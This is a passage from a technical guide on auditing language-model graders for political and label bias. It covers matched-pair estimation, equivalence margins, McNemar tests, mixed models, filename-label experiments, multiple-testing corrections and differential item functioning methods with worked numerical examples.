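Ballı then read the texts and found that the graders' output limit of five tokens (words or parts of words) had also applied to one of the two models that wrote the answers. That model's false Turkish answers stopped after about two words. Of these, 81 per cent were the start of a conversational phrase such as "of course", and 12 per cent were identical to the correct answer, so no grader could have told the two apart. With the limit corrected, GLM scored 100 per cent on that model's texts too.

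More data and replication did not help because they used the same broken texts. The fault also distorted a real bias. DeepSeek's model appeared to prefer plain text to text with a bullet point when the answers were very short, but preferred the bullet point when they were long.

An auditor can check a label swap mechanically by reversing the substitution and confirming that the two texts are then identical. Software engineers call a mechanical check of correctness a test oracle. Ballı tried a check of this kind on a program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences, after making it skip 20 of them. A simple comparison with the originals found all 20. Mirrored texts written by a language model have no such check, so someone has to read them.

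Ballı recommends comparing text lengths and reading 15 to 20 texts from each condition before calculating any results. If a share p of the texts is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty text with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty text, it takes 13 texts if 30 per cent are faulty, 44 if 10 per cent are, and 90 if 5 per cent are. In an audit of political arguments, left-leaning and right-leaning texts count as separate conditions, as do texts from different writers, because a fault that affects only one condition can look like bias.

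## Estimating the bias from matched pairs

The auditor estimates the grader's directional bias by averaging the score differences across the matched pairs. The calculation is simple, and most mistakes come from how the auditor collects the scores and what the auditor counts as one observation.

### Collecting the scores

The auditor shuffles all the texts into one list and sends each to the grader in a separate call, with no earlier conversation. Shuffling protects against changes to the grader during the run. If all the left-leaning texts went first and the provider updated the model halfway through, the update would look like bias. Separate calls are necessary because earlier messages in a conversation can shift a model's later judgements, an effect that *AMEL* (2026) found in at least 10 of 12 models.

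The grader should run with the same prompt and settings as in the real evaluation, including the temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. Setting the temperature to zero would make repeated calls agree, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting, because the change can itself bias the average score. Suppose a grader gives the left-leaning text a 6 in 45 per cent of calls and a 7 in the rest, and the right-leaning text a 6 in 60 per cent and a 7 in the rest. The average gap is 0.15 points. At temperature zero, the grader would always give each text its most likely score, a 7 for the left-leaning text and a 6 for the right-leaning one, and the gap would become a full point.

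The auditor subtracts the right-leaning score from the left-leaning score in each pair, so a positive difference favours the left. If the grader scored each text several times, the auditor averages those scores first. Each pair contributes only one difference because repeated scores of one text all depend on the same wording. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), for example, sampled 200 replies to each short scenario but grouped them by scenario when calculating standard errors.

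Pairs can also depend on one another. If the auditor writes six pairs on rent control from one template, a quirk of that template affects all six. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worded each test question in six ways and treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. An auditor can treat each group of related pairs the same way by calculating clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group, or by resampling whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error.

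### A worked case

Suppose the grader of policy arguments scores 200 independent pairs once each. The mean difference is 0.30 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 (all illustrative). The standard error is

1.5 / √200 = 0.106

and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or about 0.09 to 0.51. Zero lies outside the interval, so the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005). It measures the grader's bias only if the pairs are equally good on average.

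Comparing texts within pairs makes the estimate more precise. Some topics are easier to argue well than others, so the two scores in a pair tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. If the scores on each side have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, an analysis that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 0.15 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.59, which barely excludes zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how repeated-measures analysis of variance extends the same test to more than two versions, such as arguments for five parties.

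### Is the bias small enough to ignore?

With enough pairs, even a trivial bias is statistically significant. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 240 grader designs with human ratings of sentiment and toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. About two-thirds of the designs differed significantly from the human ratings, but only 7 per cent were off by more than 0.3 points on average. Conversely, a non-significant result does not prove there is no bias.

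An equivalence test addresses both problems. The auditor fixes a margin, the smallest bias that would matter, and tests whether the real bias is smaller. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.5, one test checks whether the data rule out a bias of 0.5 or more towards the left, and the other does the same for the right. If both are significant at the 5 per cent level, the auditor concludes that the bias is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval is 90 per cent because each test leaves 5 per cent in one tail. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must be significant, according to the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*.

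In the worked case, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to 0.47. The whole interval is above zero, so the grader favours the left, but it passes because the bias is smaller than the 0.5-point margin. The table shows this result alongside three other possible outcomes, all illustrative and with the same margin.

| Pairs | Mean difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
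| 200 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.07 to 0.27 | No bias detected; any bias is within the margin |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.47 | Biased, but within the margin |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.81 | 0.43 to 0.77 | Biased, possibly by more than the margin |
| 50 | 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.72 | −0.05 to 0.65 | Undetermined |

With 50 pairs, the same mean difference of 0.30 is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a bias of 0.6, so an auditor would be wrong to report "no bias".

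### Who sets the margin, and when

The people who will rely on the scores should set the margin before anyone has seen the results. A grader's developer benefits from a wide margin, and anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin that the grader passes. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe the extreme case, in which a researcher sets the margin just outside the observed confidence interval, so the test passes whatever the true effect.

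The people who must accept the result also need to agree with the margin, so fixing it early is not enough. Campbell and Gustafson cite two trials of ximelagatran, a drug meant to replace the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, and both trials met it. But advisers to the US drug regulator judged the margin too generous, there were also concerns about liver damage, and the regulator refused approval.

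Evaluators should choose a grader's margin based on the decision that the scores feed into. Suppose that scores on both sides are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the pass mark is the average score. A half-point penalty would cut the pass rate for right-leaning arguments from 50 to 37 per cent, which few evaluators would call negligible. To keep the gap in pass rates below 5 percentage points, the margin would have to be about 0.19, and the grader in the worked case would fail.

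Other ways of choosing a margin are easier but less convincing here. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested whether people rated the two texts in each of 250 pairs as equally good, and they did on all eight comparisons. Its margin was 0.30 points on a five-point scale, justified as less than a tenth of the range, but a fraction of the scale has no link to the consequences of a bias. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin on the natural variation among human annotators, which makes sense for testing whether a model can stand in for an annotator. That margin is too lenient for directional bias, because much of the disagreement between people averages out over many texts and a bias does not.

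Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. In an audit, this would favour small samples by giving them wider margins. For 80 per cent power at zero bias, the margin would be about 0.31 with 200 pairs and 0.62 with 50.

If nobody set a margin in advance, the auditor can still report which sizes of bias the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these limits exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. In the worked case, the auditor could say that the data rule out a bias of about half a point or more, and let readers decide whether that is reassuring.

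### Pass or fail

Some graders only pass or fail a text, and some evaluators only check whether a score reaches a cutoff. Suppose the 200 pairs gave the following illustrative results.

| | Right-leaning text passes | Right-leaning text fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-leaning text passes** | 96 | 30 |
| **Left-leaning text fails** | 14 | 60 |

The pass rates are 63 per cent for the left and 55 per cent for the right. McNemar's test uses only the 44 discordant pairs, in which one text passes and the other fails. If the grader treats both sides alike, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

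(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.8

which exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level (p ≈ 0.016). The estimated gap in pass rates is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 14.

Statistical software offers several versions of this test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared them in 9,595 scenarios. It recommends against the exact conditional test and the version with a continuity correction because both miss too many real differences. The simple formula above had a false-positive rate of at most 5.4 per cent. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5 per cent, and it needed only a few more pairs. In this example, the mid-p test also gives p ≈ 0.016, and the exact test gives 0.023.

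A pass/fail audit has less statistical power than its number of pairs suggests, because only discordant pairs, where the two verdicts differ, carry information about the direction of bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimated that a significant result on its 400 paired judgements would take roughly 40 to 50 discordant pairs. With 44 discordant pairs, the result is significant only if the split is at least as uneven as 29 to 15.

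### More repeats or more pairs

The auditor can make the estimate more precise by grading the same texts again or by adding new pairs. With n pairs and r calls per text, the variance of the mean difference is

(σ_u² + 2σ_ε²/r) / n

Here σ_u² is the variance across pairs of the true score difference, which is the difference that would remain after averaging unlimited repeat gradings. The term σ_ε² is the variance across calls of the grader's score for one text, and it is doubled because each pair has two texts. Grading the same pairs again reduces only the σ_ε² term, whereas adding pairs reduces both terms.

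In the worked case, let σ_u² = 1.44 and σ_ε² = 0.405. With one call per text, the variance of a single difference is 1.44 + 2 × 0.405 = 2.25, which matches the standard deviation of 1.5.

| Pairs | Calls per text | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 0.106 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.087 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.034 |

For the same number of calls, adding new pairs reduces the standard error far more than repeating existing ones. With 200 pairs, even infinitely many repeats would only bring it down to 0.085. An auditor who wrongly treated ten repeats of 200 pairs as 2,000 independent differences would report a standard error of 0.034 instead of the correct 0.087.

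Published results differ on how useful repeats are. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that put new questions first. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the randomness in their answers was usually larger than the variation between questions. On one coding benchmark, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of that from randomness in the answers. If the same ratio held in the worked case, ten repeats would cut the standard error from 0.106 to 0.037, almost as much as using ten times as many pairs would.

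The right balance between new pairs and repeated calls depends on the ratio of σ_u² to 2σ_ε², which the auditor can estimate from a pilot with a few repeats of each text. Writing and checking a good pair takes people time, while a call usually costs less than a cent, so a few repeats are worth having even when new pairs would be more informative. In the worked case, the first four calls provide most of the benefit, reducing the standard error to 0.091.

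The same quantities determine how many pairs an audit needs. An audit has 80 per cent power to detect a bias of about 2.8 standard errors, so 200 pairs with one call per text can detect a bias of 0.30. An equivalence test can need more pairs, depending on the margin and the true bias. With a margin of 0.5 and a true bias of zero, about 78 pairs are enough for 80 per cent power. If the true bias is 0.30, the auditor needs about 348, and an audit of 200 pairs would pass the grader only about 60 per cent of the time. With a margin of 0.2, the auditor needs about 480 pairs even if the true bias is zero.

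Adding pairs or repeats does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader and prompt. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three models graded the same responses, and differences between the graders' average scores accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the overall result. This uncertainty matters for a claim about LLM graders in general, or about the same grader after someone rewrites the rubric, but not for a claim about one grader with one prompt.

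### Average bias and pair-specific bias

The average can conceal large biases that point in opposite directions. A mixed model, a regression that includes both fixed averages and random variation between groups, estimates the two separately. For the k-th score of the text on side s in pair i, the model is

Y = μ + b_i + (β + u_i)x_s + ε

where x_s is ½ for the left-leaning text and −½ for the right-leaning one. The term b_i allows some pairs to score higher than others on both sides. The average bias is β, u_i is how far the difference in pair i departs from that average, and ε is call-to-call noise. The model estimates the variance of u_i, which is the σ_u² in the formula above. It needs repeated scores to do so, because with one call per text, pair-specific bias and noise look the same.

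In the worked case, β is 0.30 and the standard deviation of u_i is 1.2. If the u_i are normally distributed, the grader favours the right-leaning text in about 40 per cent of pairs, despite its average lean to the left. Some of this spread comes from real differences in quality in mirrored pairs, whereas in a label swap all of it comes from the grader's reaction to the label.

The auditor has to include u_i explicitly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, fitted a mixed model to measure how a text's stated author affects its score. In this model, average scores could vary between graders and between texts, and the label's effect could depend on who really wrote the text but was otherwise the same for every text. Such a model is adequate for estimating an average effect, but it cannot show how much the effect varies between texts.

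Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead avoid cancellation by reporting the average absolute error. For matched pairs, noise alone makes this average positive. In the worked case, with one call per text, a grader with no bias on any pair would still show an average absolute difference of about 0.7 points.

### Popov's filename experiment

A label swap with unusually many repeats shows how much pair-specific bias can matter. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to rate the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. The documents, all written by Popov and never put online, were an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer, and part of an unfinished popular book.

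Each document appeared under six filenames. One was "Document", and the other five also named its source as Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each grader marked every combination of document and filename 152 times, in separate conversations and in random order, which gave 10,944 marks.

The average effects were small and inconsistent. Compared with the neutral and Sergey filenames, an AI label lowered marks by 0.09 points with GPT as the grader and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised them by 0.12 with Claude. The graders did not consistently give higher marks to documents labeled with their own model family. The average difference between the Chen and Sergey filenames was also close to zero, but the difference varied widely between documents.

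| Chen minus Sergey | Exam answer | Assignment | Chess | Book | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.03 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.28 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.24 | −0.11 | +0.01 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Gemini's average of −0.05 combines a bonus of 0.24 for Chen on the exam answer with a penalty of 0.35 on the book. Neither is trivial, since all the marks in the experiment fell between 2.5 and 6.8. With 152 repeats per filename, the large differences are very unlikely to be noise.

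The four documents cannot show whether Gemini is biased against Chen in general. Popov's 95 per cent interval for the average, −0.085 to −0.022, excludes zero, but it reflects only the variation between calls, so it applies only to these four documents. For documents in general, the observations are the four differences in the table, which give an interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.34. Repeating the calls on the same documents a thousand times would hardly change this interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all questions of that kind. The four documents also cannot show what triggers the bonus or the penalty, because they differ in length, subject and audience.

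Popov then ran a second experiment with more texts and fewer repeats. Three model families each wrote a text for each of 30 briefs, producing 90 texts. Each text appeared under eight filenames, now including a version number and the name Catherine. Each grader marked every text under every filename 12 times, for a total of 25,920 marks. Popov treated the brief as the unit of analysis. This time all three graders marked texts with AI labels lower than texts with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. GPT and Gemini did so on all 30 briefs.

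The larger set of texts also gave a more precise estimate of how much of the labels' effect is constant across texts. For Claude, the constant part accounted for 19 per cent of the label-related variance in the first experiment (interval 10 to 88 per cent) and 18 per cent in the second (interval 13 to 26 per cent). For the other two graders it was about 63 per cent. Most of the labels' effect on Claude's grading therefore depended on the text, and an audit that reported only averages would have missed that part.

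Neither experiment tested political arguments, and the effects may depend on how the grader receives the filename. Popov had to write the filename into the prompt, and on the exam answer the Claude label raised Claude's average mark from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small trial using Anthropic's own software, the label had no effect when the text was in the prompt (5.57 and 5.58), but lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49 when Popov uploaded the document as a file. An audit should therefore give texts to the grader exactly as the evaluation does.

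### Testing many topics or targets

Bias can vary from text to text, so an auditor will usually want results for each topic or target as well as the average. But every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 15 independent topics at the 5 per cent level and there is no bias on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 54 per cent.

Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The p-values before that one count as findings. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05k/m, finds the last one that meets its threshold, and counts it and all smaller ones as findings. This is less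 strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5 per cent. The table shows both methods applied to illustrative results for five topics.

| Topic | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Carbon taxes | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Immigration | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| Policing | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
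| School choice | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report bias on four topics. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three and Holm leaves two. Holm suits an audit in which one finding would be enough to reject the grader, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for topics that deserve a closer look. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used Benjamini-Hochberg for 330 tests across 30 areas and 11 models. With either method, m has to include every test the auditor ran, even those left out of the final report.

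Dividing the pairs among topics also reduces precision. If the 200 pairs cover ten topics equally, each topic has 20 pairs and a standard error of 0.34. The audit could then reliably detect only biases of about 0.9 points or more within a topic. No topic could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5, even if its mean difference were zero, because the 90 per cent interval would extend about 0.55 points each way. An auditor who wants to show that the bias is within the margin on each topic has to plan for enough pairs per topic from the start, or add topic to the mixed model, which stabilises each topic's estimate by pulling it towards the overall average.

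## Testing for differential item functioning when texts are not paired

An auditor often has to work with unpaired texts, such as the arguments a model produced in a real evaluation. To avoid mistaking a real difference in quality for bias, the auditor groups the texts by quality and compares the two sides within each group. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) make this comparison, with the grader's verdict or its score on one criterion as the item.

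### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Suppose the grader of policy arguments passes or fails 400 arguments from each side. Experts who have not seen the verdicts sort the same arguments into low and high quality. All figures are illustrative.

| Quality | Left-leaning arguments that pass | Right-leaning arguments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| High | 210 of 300 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
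| All | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

The left-leaning arguments pass 15 percentage points more often overall, but at each level of quality the right-leaning arguments pass 10 points more often. The overall gap favors the left-leaning arguments only because three-quarters of them are of high quality, compared with a quarter of the right-leaning ones. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would suspect the grader of a bias toward the left, when its bias is toward the right.

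The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the quality levels into one estimate:

1. At each level, count the left-leaning passes (A) and fails (B), the right-leaning passes (C) and fails (D), and all the texts (N).
2. Calculate AD/N and BC/N. For low quality, these are 20 × 210 / 400 = 10.5 and 80 × 90 / 400 = 18. For high quality, they are 210 × 20 / 400 = 10.5 and 90 × 80 / 400 = 18.
3. Add up each quantity across the levels and divide the first sum by the second. The result is the common odds ratio, α = 21 / 36 = 0.583.

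At equal quality, a left-leaning argument's odds of passing are 0.583 times those of a right-leaning one. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.40 to 0.86.

For the significance test, the auditor calculates how many left-leaning arguments would pass if side made no difference. Of the 400 low-quality arguments, 110 pass, and a quarter of the 400 are left-leaning, so the expected number is 27.5. For the high-quality arguments, it is 217.5. The actual total of 230 is 15 below the expected 245. Squaring this shortfall and dividing by its variance, about 30, gives 7.5, well above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84 (p ≈ 0.006).

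Odds ratios are awkward to compare, because a ratio of 0.5 is as large an effect as a ratio of 2. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind many large exams, therefore converts them to a symmetric scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(0.583) = 1.27

The sign of delta depends on which group the auditor calls the reference group and which the focal group, the one that might be at a disadvantage. If the left is the reference group and the right is the focal group, a positive delta favours the right. The sign is easy to misread. Briggs's tutorial on DIF gives two opposite readings of an odds ratio below 1 within a few lines. An auditor can catch this mistake by comparing the sign with the groups' pass rates at each level of quality.

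### The ETS categories

ETS sorts exam questions into three categories by the size and statistical significance of delta. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) sets out the rules.

| Category | Rule | Use in ETS exams |
|---|---|---|
| A (little or no DIF) | Delta is not significantly different from 0, or is below 1.0 in absolute value | First choice |
| B (small to moderate) | Everything else | Only if category A runs short |
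| C (large) | Delta is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.0 | Only if essential, with a written justification and an independent review |

A delta of 1.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53 or its inverse, 0.65. A delta of 1.5 corresponds to about 1.89 or 0.53. The illustrative grader's delta of 1.27 is significant and falls in category B.

Briggs applied these categories to a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys. On one question the boys led by 7.6 percentage points, but after matching on total score the question fell in category A. Another question fell in category B, although the girls led by only 3 points. Eight questions showed statistically significant DIF, but only three of them reached category B and none reached C.

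Category C is hard to reach with a small sample. According to a rule of thumb in *DIF*, a page in the manual for the psychometrics program Winsteps, the estimated delta has to be about two standard errors above 1.0. The standard error in the worked example is 0.47, so the estimate would have to be about 1.9. If the true delta were 1.5, an audit of this size would put the grader in category C less than a fifth of the time. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often has low detection rates even with large samples. One reason is that an item whose true delta is exactly 1.5 has only an even chance of an estimate above 1.5, however many people answer it. A result outside category C therefore does not show that the grader is unbiased.

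The thresholds also come from exams with dozens of questions, where a moderate bias on one question barely changes the total. In a model-graded evaluation, however, the grader's verdict may be the whole result. In the worked example, category B corresponds to a gap of 10 percentage points in pass rates at equal quality, which many evaluators would find unacceptable.

### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel can miss a bias that changes direction with argument quality. Suppose only 60 of the 100 high-quality right-leaning arguments pass, and the rest of the table stays the same. The grader now favours the right by 10 percentage points among low-quality arguments and the left by 10 among high-quality ones. These biases cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

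Logistic regression can detect this pattern. Its ordinal version also uses the full scale from 1 to 10, not just a pass or a fail. For each score k from 2 to 10, it models the odds that a text's score Y is at least k:

ln[P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = a_k + b₁Q + b₂G + b₃(Q × G)

Here Q is the text's quality on the matching variable, and G is 0 for a left-leaning text and 1 for a right-leaning one. The constants a_k reflect how hard each score is to reach. The quality term, b₁, measures how strongly scores rise with quality. The group term, b₂, shifts one side's odds by the same factor at every level of quality, so it captures uniform DIF. The interaction term, b₃, lets the gap between the sides change with quality, so it captures non-uniform DIF.

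The auditor fits the model three times, first with quality alone, then with the group term added, and finally with the interaction added. A significantly better fit at the second stage indicates uniform DIF, and a further improvement at the third indicates non-uniform DIF. Once the interaction is in the model, b₂ describes only the gap at Q = 0, so the auditor should take the estimate of uniform DIF from the second fit.

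For the original table, with Q = 0 for low quality and 1 for high, the regression gives b₂ = 0.54 and b₃ = 0. This b₂ is the negative logarithm of the common odds ratio, so the two methods agree. For the altered table, b₃ is −0.98 (p ≈ 0.008), so the regression detects the bias that Mantel-Haenszel did not detect.

Evaluators may find log-odds hard to interpret. An alternative is the standardised mean difference, which is in points on the grader's own scale. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluated this measure, among others, for items with more than two possible scores. The auditor subtracts the mean score of left-leaning texts from that of right-leaning texts at each level of quality, then averages the differences, weighting each level by its number of right-leaning texts. The auditor can compare the result with a margin fixed in advance,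 as with matched pairs.

### Which method, and how many texts

Mantel-Haenszel is easy to calculate and check by hand, and makes no assumption about how pass rates rise with quality. But it requires grouping texts into discrete quality levels. If the levels are broad, the side with better texts overall will tend to have better texts within each level too, and that difference will look like bias. Briggs, for example, used ten levels for 1,500 pupils.

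Logistic regression can use a continuous measure of quality and can adjust for length, topic or writer. But it assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with quality, and the ordinal version assumes that the other terms have the same effect at every score. It also needs more texts to give stable estimates, especially of the interaction. For a grader that scores from 1 to 10, ordinal regression is usually the better main analysis, with Mantel-Haenszel on a pass mark as a check.

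For a pass/fail verdict, an audit needs about 700 texts in total for 80 per cent power to detect a delta of 1.0, or about 310 for a delta of 1.5. These figures assume the best case, where half the texts pass and both sides have the same spread of quality. With the uneven spread in the worked example, the totals roughly double, to about 1,360 and 600. Full scores carry more information than pass/fail verdicts, because splitting normally distributed scores at their average discards about a third of the information. As with matched pairs, repeated scores of the same text do not count as additional texts.

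If one side has no texts at a given quality level, the auditor should leave out the other side's texts at that level, because otherwise the regression would extrapolate.

### Choosing the matching variable

The result depends heavily on how the auditor measures quality. The four main options are the grader's own scores, human ratings, objective correctness and another grader's scores.

Exam boards usually match test-takers on the test's own total score. Zieky acknowledges the worry that this is circular, since biased questions may have contributed to the total. ETS therefore runs the analysis, removes the questions with high DIF from the total, and repeats the analysis. Zwick found that this refinement helps when most of the DIF favours one group but can reduce detection when the DIF is balanced between groups. She advises using the refinement when the pattern is unknown.

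For a grader with four criteria, the equivalent is to test the evidence score on texts whose other three scores have the same total. This uses only scores the grader already produces, but three scores are a poor substitute for thirty exam questions. The method also cannot test the overall score or detect a bias that affects all the criteria equally.

A total score can also combine different strengths. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching on the total mainly matches pupils on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. *Applying Logistic Regression to Detect Differential Item Functioning in Multidimensional Data* describes the same problem for totals that combine weakly correlated parts. If left-leaning arguments tend to have better evidence and right-leaning ones tend to be clearer, a grader that scores both accurately will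 seem to favour the left on evidence when texts are matched on the total.

*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a system that uses human ratings, which are independent of the grader, to test graders of schoolwork for bias against dialects and second-language English. The grader never receives the pupil's group, which the system adds only after scoring. The system assigns categories A to C only to biases against the group of concern, whereas a political audit should cover bias in both directions.

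But the human ratings must themselves be unbiased, because matching on a biased measure makes the DIF results misleading (*Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles*). Differences between sets of markers can have a similar effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 graders with human scores on two collections of essays, and 5 of the graders differed significantly in severity between the collections. Each collection had its own human markers and rubric, so the differences may come from those rather than from the essays. In a political audit, the same people should rate both sides' texts.

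Objective correctness, such as the number of factual errors or whether a calculation is right, depends least on anyone's opinion. It can also change how we interpret an apparent bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites earlier work arguing that strong models prefer their own answers largely because those answers really are better. For policy arguments, though, correctness covers only part of the rubric, since two arguments without errors can differ greatly in clarity.

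Scores from another model are cheap and consistent, but that model may share the bias being tested. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models with experts who had rated replies to hateful posts. When choosing the better of two replies to the same post, OLMo 2 32B had an average agreement of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor who matched texts on another model's scores would mostly be testing whether the grader differs from other models.

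Ratings from a politically balanced human panel are therefore the best general choice of matching variable, ideally with an objective measure as a second. If the estimated bias differs markedly between the two, at least one is probably a poor measure of the quality the rubric rewards.

### How measurement error creates false bias

Random error in the matching variable can create false DIF when one side's texts are better on average. For example, an unbiased grader might pass 20 per cent of low-quality and 70 per cent of high-quality arguments on both sides. As before, 300 of the 400 left-leaning arguments and 100 of the 400 right-leaning ones are of high quality, but this time the experts put 20 per cent of the arguments at each level in the wrong quality group. The table shows the expected results.

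| Experts' label | Left: truly high / truly low | Right: truly high / truly low | Left pass rate | Right pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 / 80 | 20 / 240 | 41% | 24% |
| High | 240 / 20 | 80 / 60 | 66% | 49% |

Left-leaning arguments now appear to have an advantage of about 18 points over right-leaning arguments of equal quality. The common odds ratio is 2.16 and delta is −1.81, which puts an unbiased grader in category C. This happens because there are more good left-leaning arguments for the experts to mislabel. Among the arguments the experts call low quality, 43 per cent of the left-leaning ones are actually good, compared with 8 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

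For continuous scores, if quality and error are both normally distributed and the grader's average score equals true quality, the false gap is

(1 − ρ) × (μ_L − μ_R)

where μ_L and μ_R are the average quality of each side's texts. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in the matching variable, within each side, that reflects real quality. With averages of 6.5 and 5.5 and a reliability of 0.7, an unbiased grader appears to favour the left by 0.3 points. A larger sample does not shrink this gap, and only makes it more statistically significant.

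The false gap always favours the side with the better texts. In the first worked example, the left had the better arguments, yet the grader favoured the right. Random error in the experts' sorting cannot explain this preference, and the real bias is probably larger than the estimate.

DeMars (2010), in *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, identifies this kind of mismatch as a cause of false DIF in exams. *Type I Error Inflation in DIF Identification With Mantel-Haenszel* describes how false DIF can also arise when groups differ in ability and some questions separate strong from weak pupils better than others. By contrast, *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF*, a report from the testing organisation ACT, found that matching on observed scores and matching on true ability gave similar odds ratios, even for groups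 with quite different distributions. The formula suggests that this agreement depends on reliability. It may hold for a long exam, but a single person's rating of an essay is much noisier than an exam total.

The most direct remedy is to use more raters. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.8, and the false gap in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2 points. The auditor can estimate the reliability, ρ, by correlating two independent sets of ratings for texts from the same side, then replace each text's rating X with ρX + (1 − ρ)μ, where μ is the average rating for its side, and match on the result. Dropping texts until both sides have the same average rating does not work, because the true quality of the remaining texts would still differ between the sides.

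### Self-preference after controlling for quality

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests whether language models favour their own work, and shows how much a result can depend on the way researchers control for quality. To remove differences in writing style, the study had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing which model had made them.

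In the raw scores, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers then fitted a regression that allowed for each grader's severity and for the ten graders' combined rating of each model's selections, which in effect served as the matching variable.

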